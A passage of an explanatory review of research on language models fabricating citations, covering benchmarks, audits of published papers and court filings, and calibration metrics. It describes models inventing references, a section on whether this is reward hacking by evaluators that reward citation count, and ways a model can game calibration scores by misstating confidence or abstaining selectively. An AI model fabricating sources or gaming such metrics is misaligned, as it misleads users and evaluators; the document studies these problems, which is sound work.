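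The test measures whether a model can reproduce a particular court's citations from memory, which even a good lawyer would struggle to do. A model loses points for naming a real and relevant case that the court did not cite, and for omitting any that it did. Chen and colleagues also limited most answers to 400 tokens, which leaves room for only a short list. These scores therefore do not mean that more than 90% of the cases were invented.

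Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate", the share of low-scoring responses (40 points or fewer) that name at least one specific case instead of abstaining. It was above 94% for 20 of the models and 89% for GPT-5-mini. This is not a fabrication rate either, because the cases named may be real and the calculation excludes higher-scoring responses. The models rarely abstained when they failed, but the prompt gave them little reason to, since it told them to act as a legal research expert and list the citations directly.

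A second experiment added an instruction not to guess. The misleading answer rate fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. The share of correct citations stayed near zero for all three. With the instruction, two of the models abstained more often, but they still couldn't cite cases they had not memorised.

The models did much better when they were given a citation. They scored 41 to 76 on finding and correcting altered citations, and 67 to 96 on judging whether a cited case was the right one. Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose model, scored highest on the second task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70, so the task probably doesn't measure legal knowledge alone.

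### Models that can search

Xu and colleagues found little sign that search reduces fabrication, even though a model that has found a paper can copy its details. With search and reasoning switched on, nine of their 13 models changed by less than one percentage point, and GPT-5 did 16 points worse. The small changes suggest that many of the models made little use of search. The researchers controlled these features through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and they caution that its settings may not match the companies' own search tools. Because they always switched search and reasoning on together, it is unclear which made GPT-5 worse.

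*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides stronger evidence on search, but it covers web links, not bibliographic references. The paper counts a link as fabricated if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy from any date. Across ten systems, the share of fabricated links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deep Research mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report.

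Separating fabricated links from dead ones gives some idea of what went wrong. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's Deep Research failed to open, but most of those pages had once existed, so the system had probably found them in an outdated search index. For four other OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, none of the links that failed to open had an archived copy. These models may have made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results.

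Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that blocked their program. But the method can also inflate the rates, since a real page that the archive never saved would count as fabricated. The test would also miss an invented title or author attached to a working link.

For newer models, the paper reports only the share of links that failed to open: 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a smaller set of questions, the models could use a tool to test each link and then replace any that failed. Claude's share of dead links fell from 4.9% to 0.8%.

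No published study appears to compare fabrication rates for the leading models of late 2026 with and without search. The closest are Onweller and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which measured whether links worked and supported the claims, with search always available. Older fabrication rates aren't a reliable guide to these models. Newer models may do much better, as GPT-5-mini did, but the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that improvement can't be assumed.

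### Post-training and the request for citations

Naboulsi compared versions of the same model at successive stages of training. Comparing different companies' models can't show what makes a model fabricate references, because the models differ in size, training text and post-training all at once. Naboulsi preregistered the study and published the hypotheses, the statistical tests and the rules for excluding data before querying any model.

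The main analysis used twelve open-weight checkpoints, which are saved versions of models that anyone can download. They come from three series, two starting from Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and one from OLMo 2 (13 billion). Each series has a base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final release. The models answered from memory, without search.

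Each checkpoint answered 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine, and computing and related sciences. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 about obscure works and 100 about works that do not exist. The obscure works had between 2 and 49 citations, and the well-known scientific papers had at least 1,000. Naboulsi searched four databases to make sure that the nonexistent works did not closely resemble real ones.

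The models answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 responses:

- The neutral prompt contained only the question.
- The citation prompt also asked for at least two academic citations.
- The abstention prompt added that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation.
- The length prompt asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs and did not mention sources.

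Naboulsi measured the share of responses with at least one fabricated or misgrounded citation. The checker never recorded a misgrounded citation, so in practice the measure covers only fabricated ones. Naboulsi counted responses without citations as free of fabrication and excluded 355 responses whose only citations were unverifiable.

| Models | Figure | Neutral prompt | Citation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
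| Base | Observed | 15.8% | 2.5% |
| Base | Estimated | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | Observed | 39.5% | 68.9% |
| Post-trained | Estimated | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations raised the estimated rate by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models. The pattern was similar in all three fields. These estimates, which Naboulsi treats as the main result, come from a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between checkpoints.

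The base models had low rates because they seldom cited anything, and a response without citations can't contain a fabricated one. This isn't a sign of caution, since base models often continue a prompt without doing what it asks. Across the four prompts, only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's responses contained a citation, compared with 76% for the final release. The two Llama base models included citations in about 20% of their responses, and their final versions did so in 80% to 84%.

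Naboulsi later added another post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-72B. The post-trained result barely changed, with an estimated rise from 35.2% to 74.9%. The fall in base models mostly disappeared, with the rate going only from 11.9% to 10.1%. This was because the Qwen base model's observed rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi could not explain why this model behaved like a post-trained one.

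The length prompt tested whether the citation prompt raises fabrication only because it produces longer answers, which have more room for references. For post-trained models, the estimated rate was 45.5% with the length prompt and 73.8% with the citation prompt, weighted slightly differently from the table. The difference is 28.4 points (95% confidence interval 25.6 to 31.1). Naboulsi had decided in advance to count any difference of 5 points or more as an effect of the citation request itself. An earlier trial on one closed model had found a slight difference in the opposite direction, so this rule was not chosen to fit an expected result.

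Some of that effect comes from measuring fabrication per response, because a response with more citations has more chances to contain a fabricated one, even if the rate per citation stays the same. The length prompt led slightly more responses to include a citation (70% compared with 67%, across all twelve checkpoints), but the citation prompt produced more citations per response (1.48 compared with 0.97). When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio for the difference between post-trained and base models fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. The request therefore seems to do more than increase the number of citations, but the adjustment can't separate the two effects cleanly because the request itself changes that number.

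The abstention prompt reduced the share of responses with any citation to 32%, from 68% with the neutral prompt. The 68% figure seems to conflict with Naser's finding that models cite nothing unless asked. This is probably because Naboulsi's questions concern particular works, so a model can hardly answer without naming one, whereas Naser's control asked about general topics.

### The failed prediction about obscure works

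Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most sharply for obscure works. If models fabricate only because they can't recall a reference, they should behave much the same whether a work is obscure or nonexistent, since they can't produce a correct citation in either case. If training rewards fabrication, Naboulsi argued, their behavior should differ between the two cases, because only the obscure work has a correct citation.

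The prediction failed. The estimated fabrication rate for obscure works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but the rate for well-known works rose too. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew by 9% more for obscure works than for well-known ones (95% confidence interval from 2% less to 21% more). The odds grew more slowly for nonexistent works than for well-known ones, possibly because fabrication there started high and had less room to rise.

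The twelve checkpoints were too few for a firm conclusion. Naboulsi had planned to use 23, and with twelve the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Fifteen checkpoints raised that chance to 83%. With those fifteen, the odds of fabrication grew by 7% less for obscure works than for well-known ones, with an interval from 14% less to 1% more. This is fairly good evidence that post-training does not concentrate fabrication on obscure works, at least in these models.

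The experiment is weaker evidence against the idea that training rewards fabrication. A model that never learned of an obscure paper has no obvious way to tell it from an invented one. If it can't tell them apart and has learned to fabricate for reward, it would fabricate answers to both questions, and the experiment would find no difference.

Naboulsi also tested whether a model's internal states differ between real and fabricated citations. A simple classifier trained on these states in the 8-billion-parameter post-trained Llama separated the two with an AUC of 0.886 on questions not used in training. A classifier trained on true and false general statements, some from TruthfulQA, did no better than chance on citations. The signal could help detect fabrication, but it might reflect how familiar the names and titles are to the model rather than whether the citation is real.

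### Reward hacking or instruction-following

Reward hacking means doing well on a proxy for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. In post-training, the proxy may be the approval of human raters or of a program trained to imitate them. If these evaluators prefer answers with sources but don't look the sources up, they will approve of a fabricated citation as much as a real one. Training would then teach models to cite more, whether or not the works exist.

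Naboulsi tested whether such an evaluator would favour fabrication by training a simple program to compare answers by their number of citations and by how plausible the format, authors and venues looked. The program did not check whether the cited works existed. It rated the final version of OLMo 2 above the base model in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The program therefore rewarded the number of citations rather than their plausibility. Nobody has shown that the evaluators used to train these models behave in the same way.

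Instruction-following alone would produce the same main result. A post-trained model asked for two citations may supply two even if it can recall none and hasn't learned that fabrication is rewarded. The length prompt doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that models respond differently to a request for citations than to a request for length.

Several of Naboulsi's results fit this simpler explanation better. Most of the rise in fabrication appeared after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without any reward. Later preference training may have added to it, but the estimates for the stages overlap. The Qwen base model also responded to the citation prompt in the same way as the post-trained models, which is hard to reconcile with reward hacking if the base model really had no preference training.

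The two explanations can both be true. If evaluators reward a model for following instructions and never check its sources, the model can earn that reward by inventing citations on request. Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

The study's exact percentages are less secure than its main contrast, between base and post-trained models. The percentages depend on the error-prone checker described above, and Naboulsi, the sole author, was also the only annotator. The contrast held with and without the later corrections to the checker's verdicts. But the main experiment tested only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in commercial chatbots is unknown.

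Testing whether the reward or instruction-following leads models to fabricate references would require varying the reward. A researcher could train two copies of one base model on the same instructions, giving extra credit for citations to only one. If that copy fabricated more when asked for sources, the reward would be at least part of the cause. If both fabricated equally often, instruction-following would be the better explanation.

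## Fabricated references in published papers and court filings

In the experiments, a model's references went straight to a checker. In practice, an author who asks a chatbot for sources can look them up and delete the invented ones, and editors and reviewers may catch others. Records of court decisions and audits of published papers count the fabricated citations that remain in filed or published documents.

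### An estimate from unmatched titles

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers, with data up to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), whose papers have mostly not been peer reviewed, and from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical papers.

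The researchers compared titles only. A program looked for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar and accepted a title if they found the work itself or several papers that cited it.

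Some of the references that still had no match were real works missing from the indexes, so Zhao and colleagues do not call any single reference fabricated. They treat the unmatched rate before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as ordinary error and count only the later excess as fabrication. For example, if 0.5% of titles had no match before the release and 0.9% had none later, the estimated fabrication rate would be 0.4% of references.

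| Archive | References checked | Estimated fabrication rate per reference, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The paper's best-known figure, 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assumes that the trends up to August continued until December. It also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which supplies nearly two-thirds of the August total. Zhao and colleagues checked only a tenth of that archive's recent papers and appear to have scaled the result up, since 0.27% of the sample's references would be fewer than 1,000 a month. "Roughly 150,000" would better reflect the estimate's precision.

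Zhao and colleagues consider the estimate conservative because their matching allows for spelling errors and checks only the title. But the estimate could be too high if ordinary matching failures have become more common since 2022, perhaps because authors now cite more new papers that the indexes have yet to add. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in such failures would cut the PubMed Central rate from 0.27% to 0.17%. The researchers report consistent results from their sensitivity tests.

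### A count of individual references

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026 of references in about 2.5 million papers that appeared in PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They judged the references one at a time.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the researchers' program checked references. The program retrieved the record for the identifier attached to a reference and compared it with the details in the reference. If the two did not match and several filters found no innocent explanation, the program searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited work. It classed a reference as fabricated only if none of them had the work. A real work with the wrong identifier counted as a reference error.

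A check of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. News reports describe the trend using either the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference or the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and the two are easy to confuse. The table converts the share to affected papers per 10,000 so that both measures use the same scale.

| Period | Papers with at least one | Affected papers per 10,000 | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
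|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The figures for early 2026 are consistent because affected papers had about 1.6 fabricated references on average. The "twelvefold" increase in many headlines compares the number of fabricated references in 2023 with the number at the end of 2025. The share of affected papers rose about sixfold between 2023 and 2025 as a whole, and about tenfold by early 2026.

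Most affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references, but in a 2025 paper on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references the program could check were fabricated. Each of the 18 was on the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. Review articles, which summarise other studies, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types of paper. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

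### Why the two audits differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 fabricated references entered PubMed Central in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their rate for the last quarter of 2025 was 0.013% per reference. Zhao and colleagues' rate for a few months earlier is about 20 times higher. Because both rates are for PubMed Central, the difference in fields explains little of the gap. It affects the overall totals, however, since only Zhao and colleagues covered computing and social science.

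The gap more likely exists because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a limitation noted in Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). This excluded about 28.5 million references, or 23% of the total. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it could enter the audit only with a made-up identifier or one that belongs to another paper. The excluded references therefore probably contain a disproportionate share of the fabrications. A little over 1% of the excluded references would have to be fabricated to account for the whole gap.

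The two teams also handled false alarms differently. Topaz and colleagues filtered out doubtful cases and estimated that 91% of their "fabricated" verdicts were right, which implies about 360 mistakes among the 4,046. They did not estimate how many fabrications the filters discarded. Zhao and colleagues kept every unmatched title and subtracted the earlier rate to remove false alarms, which can otherwise outnumber real fabrications when fabrications are this rare.

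The count by Topaz and colleagues is the better evidence that medical papers contain fabricated references, because each one was searched for individually and not found. It is almost certainly too low as an estimate of the total. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a better guide to the scale, but its baseline and its projection to December are both uncertain.

### Audits of conferences and publishers

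Computing conferences have higher rates per paper. Xu and colleagues confirmed by hand 739 invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the 56,381 papers that eight AI and security conferences published from 2020 to 2025. That percentage includes metadata errors; 0.86% of the 56,381 papers cited a work that nobody could trace.

The 1.07% also includes papers written before chatbots were in common use. From 2020 to 2024, the yearly share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98%, averaging 0.89%. In 2025 it rose to 1.61%, 80.9% above that average. At the earlier average, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had an invalid reference. Roughly 235 did, so the excess in the year with the most AI use was only about 105 papers.

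The rise was much steeper at three conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Rao and colleagues summarise an audit by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, who found fabricated references in 0.28% of papers from 2024 and 2.59% of those from 2025. Sakai and colleagues identified 295 affected papers among 17,842.

*Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI sampled more widely, screening over 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*). Reporters then checked the 100 publications that the company's tool had ranked most suspicious. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, found that the flagged references in 22 were genuine, and could not settle the other 13.

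If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference. This is a count of publications, so it isn't directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' count of references. It may well be too low, because the tool rated several hundred other publications as having some risk of invalid references and nobody checked them by hand. The sample had no comparison group from before ChatGPT, so it can't show how many of the 65 would have appeared without ChatGPT.

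### Language models and other causes

The timing is the main reason for blaming language models. In both large audits, the rate was low and fairly steady at first, then rose steeply from mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues point out that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those written with chatbots would appear some time after the chatbots were released. But this delay is too short to explain the whole gap between the chatbots' release and the rise, since a paper submitted in early 2023 would usually have come out that year. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to use AI to find references only when chatbots gained search and research functions, but they have no direct data on which tools the authors used.

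Writing style provides a second kind of evidence. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each arXiv paper's abstract resembled AI-assisted writing. Fabrication rates were higher in papers with a stronger resemblance and in subfields with more of this writing, where the correlation was 0.441. This fits the explanation well, though the subfield correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Careless authors might also be more likely both to use a chatbot and to make their own reference errors.

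The errors often look like a language model's work. A NeurIPS paper from 2025 cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, but Xu and colleagues found no trace of it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* summarises a separate analysis of 100 fabricated or corrupted references in NeurIPS papers. That analysis classed 66 as complete inventions, and all 100 had several wrong details. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in unmatched references had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. Models similarly favour famous work when asked directly for references.

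Other causes can also leave a reference without a match:

- **Copying.** Sixteen papers cited a real paper on image recognition, *AugMix*, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the error to the "cite" button of OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers.
- **Human error or inaccessible work.** A security paper published in 2022 cited a conference paper called "Heimdallr" that does not appear in the conference's proceedings. ChatGPT had not been released when that conference took place.
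- **Paper mills.** These businesses sell authorship of low-quality or fraudulent papers. Topaz and colleagues found two authors whose names recurred on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references between them.
- **Gaps in the indexes.** Some of *Nature*'s 13 unresolved cases cited regional journals in languages other than English.

These explanations overlap, because a paper mill may use a chatbot and an author may copy a reference that a chatbot invented for someone else. A model can also garble a real reference. Guillaume Cabanac, who studies fabricated papers, found a dental article that cited one of his preprints in garbled form and named *Nature* as the journal. A co-author of the article told Naddaf and Quill that the reference came from a language model's suggestion. The journal that published the article later corrected the reference.

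Language models are probably responsible for most of the rise in fabricated references since 2024. No other explanation accounts so well for a similar increase across physics, biology, medicine and social science. But none of the audits can show who or what invented a particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues explicitly leave the cause open.

### Published rates and model rates

An audit cannot measure how often any particular model fabricates references. Suppose one author asks a chatbot for 20 references and gets eight fabricated ones. She deletes seven of them, then adds 27 references of her own. Her paper has one fabricated reference in 40, or 2.5%, although the model's rate was 40%. Another author gets 20 references, one of them fabricated, checks none of them and adds 20 of his own. His paper's rate is also 2.5%, but his model's rate was 5%.

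Authors also choose different tools. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found that none were fabricated. A rise in published fabrications could therefore mean that models have become worse, that more authors use them, or that authors check references less. We can't tell which from the published papers alone.

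Zhao and colleagues found that most fabricated references get past human review. They compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. They also estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references in arXiv submissions pass moderation, although rejected papers contain them several times as often as accepted ones.

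The 85.3% figure covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it excludes any that editors rejected because of their references. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI's tool flags about ten times as many suspicious references in submissions as in published work. Journals may therefore stop many of the worst papers but seldom repair the references in those they accept. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

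Published fabrications can also make later checks less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Their method accepts a title when several papers cite it, so an invented reference will pass the check once enough authors copy it.

### Court decisions

Fabricated citations in court filings can usually be counted only after a judge notices them and writes about them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers defended themselves by saying they had not realised that ChatGPT was not a search engine. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. Most involve fake citations, and a few involve unconfirmed allegations of AI use.

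The database held 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill reports that the database held 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

Other counts are lower because they use different rules. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had placed warnings about suspected AI citations on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively. About 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database involved people representing themselves, and about 40% involved lawyers.

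These counts can't be turned into a fabrication rate because nobody knows how many citations the courts received or how many fabrications went unnoticed. A single decision may also cover one fake case or dozens. Some of the growth probably comes from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder, and the counts could have grown even if models had not become worse. In tests by Princeton CITP, free versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o invented fewer citations than earlier versions, but GPT-5.1 then did somewhat worse, inventing 6.57% of its citations.

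Invented cases can enter legal databases, as invented papers enter Google Scholar. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his own opinion as an example. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its text with working links, some of which led to other fake cases. Both services replaced the text with an image within days. Only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, in a decision disciplining a lawyer, so the correction seems to have worked.

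### Rules on fabricated references

In 2026, arXiv announced that it may ban authors from submitting for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as fabricated references, that they did not check AI-generated content. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Tay notes that the chair of arXiv's computer science section announced the rule on social media and explained it in an interview, but that it did not appear on a formal policy page.

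ICLR, an AI conference, screened its 2026 submissions with a tool from GPTZero. The tool checked more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 of them, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to examine. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a fabricated reference but declined to tell *Nature* how many there were. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that ACL found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference.

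Automatic rejection would punish many innocent authors. Badalova and Mayr tried five free checkers on 104 references from three documents, and each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 genuine ones. Publishers differ in what they do after confirming a fabrication. Springer Nature says it withdraws the submission, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct. Publishers can correct or retract published work. Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

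Courts already had the power to punish lawyers for citing false authority, and some have added rules about AI. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Pfefferkorn observes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that fake cases kept appearing despite judges' orders on AI and training courses for lawyers. The number of recorded cases is a poor test of whether such rules work, because a court that starts checking every citation will at first find more fabrications, even if lawyers are submitting fewer.

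## Error rates that take confidence into account

The error rates given so far count every mistake equally. A model that names the wrong journal adds one error to the total whether or not it says it is unsure. An error given without a warning is more likely to do harm, because a reader who is warned knows to check the answer.

The term "confidence-calibrated error rate" has no standard definition. It could mean the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, the share of wrong answers among its confident ones, or a score that subtracts points for errors. These measures can rank the same models differently, so readers need the formula to interpret a figure published under that name.

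### Where the confidence comes from

Each of these measures requires an estimate of the model's confidence in each answer. One source is the probability the model gives each token. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. This is the probability of one exact wording, which can be lower than the model's confidence in the fact. A model that is certain of a birthday may split its probability evenly between "3 July" and "July 3", giving each about 0.5. Longer answers also tend to get lower products, whether or not they are true.

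Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked for this along with the model's best guess. The method works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, and the percentage may be no more reliable.

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from how often its repeated answers agree. Wei and colleagues asked the same question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence in it. This takes 100 times as much computation as asking once, and it needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. They compared the text of the answers, which can treat "KVOS" and "KVOS-TV" as different.

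Finally, a grader can look for hedged wording, such as "I think" or "probably". Converting these words into numbers is partly subjective. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use only two levels and treat a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty, so "probably 1912" and "at a wild guess, 1912" get the same confidence level.

The four sources can disagree about a single answer. A model's stated confidence in a date may be 95% even though it gives that date in only 60 of 100 attempts. A published calibration figure therefore applies to one source of confidence, and another source might give a different figure for the same model.

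### One example, several measures

Suppose we ask a model 100 questions. It abstains on 20, answers 50 with a stated confidence of 90%, and answers 30 with a stated confidence of 60%. Of the 50 answers at 90% confidence, 40 are right. Of the 30 at 60%, 15 are right.

The model answers 80 of the 100 questions, so its coverage is 80%. Of its answers, 25 are wrong, which is 25% of all questions and 31% of those it answered. None of these figures takes into account the model's stated confidence percentages.

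Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the stated percentages are from the truth. A researcher groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The example model was right on 80% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence and 50% of those it gave with 60% confidence. Both gaps are 10 points, so the ECE is (50/80 × 0.10) + (30/80 × 0.10) = 0.10.

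The choice of groups can change the ECE. If 23 of the 30 less confident answers had been right, instead of 15, the model would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and its ECE would be 0.125. If a researcher put all 80 of those answers into one group, the two errors would cancel out. The average confidence and the accuracy would both be 78.75%, and the ECE would be zero. Wei and colleagues used 15 equal intervals for stated confidence, which limits this cancelling but leaves fewer answers in each group.

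The Brier score avoids groups. It gives each right answer a value of 1 and each wrong answer a value of 0, then averages the squared difference between that value and the stated confidence. Lower scores are better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. For the example model, the calculation is:

(40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 15 × 0.4² + 15 × 0.6²) ÷ 80 = 16.3 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.204

Half of that total comes from the ten wrong answers given at 90% confidence. Squaring penalizes confident errors more heavily, so a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81, while one at 60% adds 0.36.

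The confident error rate counts only answers that meet a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 80%, only the 50 answers given at 90% count, and 10 of them are wrong, so the rate is 20%. At a threshold of 50%, all 80 answers count and the rate is 31%. This measure is the easiest to explain to someone who wants to know how often a sure-sounding answer is wrong. However, it can rest on few answers, and with only 50, the usual 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

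### How a model can score well without improving

A model can lower its error rate by abstaining more. If the example model gave only its 50 confident answers, its errors would fall from 25% of questions to 10%, but it would lose 15 right answers along with the 15 wrong ones, and its coverage would fall from 80% to 50%. A model can also lower its error rate among the questions it answers by answering only the easiest ones.

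ECE has a less obvious loophole. The example model is right on 68.75% of the questions it answers, so its ECE would be zero if it gave exactly that confidence every time, like the earlier model that always gives 60%. The next table compares this version with the original and includes the AUC, calculated here from the stated confidence, with ties counting as half.

| Measure | Stated 90% or 60% | Always 68.75% |
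|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong answers, share of answers given | 31% | 31% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.204 | 0.215 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Confident error rate at 80% | 20% | no answers qualify |

The Brier score is slightly worse for the constant version, as it should be. It is also hard to improve by misstating confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. But the two versions' scores differ by only 0.011, so someone who saw only those scores might miss that one version's confidence values were useless.

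A model can still lower its Brier score by choosing which questions to answer. Dropping the 30 less confident answers would reduce it to 0.17. A model that gave an absurd answer to every question, with a stated confidence of 0%, would have a perfect Brier score and ECE. Reports that give either figure also need to give accuracy and coverage.

The confident error rate is easy to manipulate because it depends on the chosen threshold. A model that stated 79% confidence in every answer would have no confident errors at a threshold of 80%. Publishing the rate at several thresholds, with the number of answers above each one, would expose this.

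The AUC measures discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues argue that discrimination limits how far a model can reduce errors by abstaining. They reviewed published results and found AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71, reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at an AUC of about 0.95.

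Those losses come from a simulation and would differ if the confidence scores were distributed differently. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting how many right answers remain at each error rate, since a single AUC also doesn't show these losses. The plot shows whether a method has made the model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, which shifts the whole curve, or only more cautious, which moves the model along the same curve.

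### A penalty for wrong answers

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 used right-or-wrong scoring, which rewards guessing. The tenth, WildBench, could give a model partial credit for saying it does not know, but under its instructions that reply may score lower than a reasonable answer containing hallucinations. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still scores better on average by guessing.

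Their proposal is to give one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. Here t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 and at 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula. The 2026 version in *Nature* has 3.)

The penalty makes t the point at which answering begins to pay. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

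p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

The denominator is always positive, so the result is positive only when p is greater than t. When p equals t, answering and abstaining are worth the same. When p is lower, the model does better on average by abstaining.

The example model can therefore use its stated confidence to decide which questions to answer. The table shows its total score over the 100 questions if it gives all 80 answers and if it gives only the 50 with a stated confidence of 90%.

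| Threshold t | Penalty per error | All 80 answers | Only the confident 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 55 | 40 |
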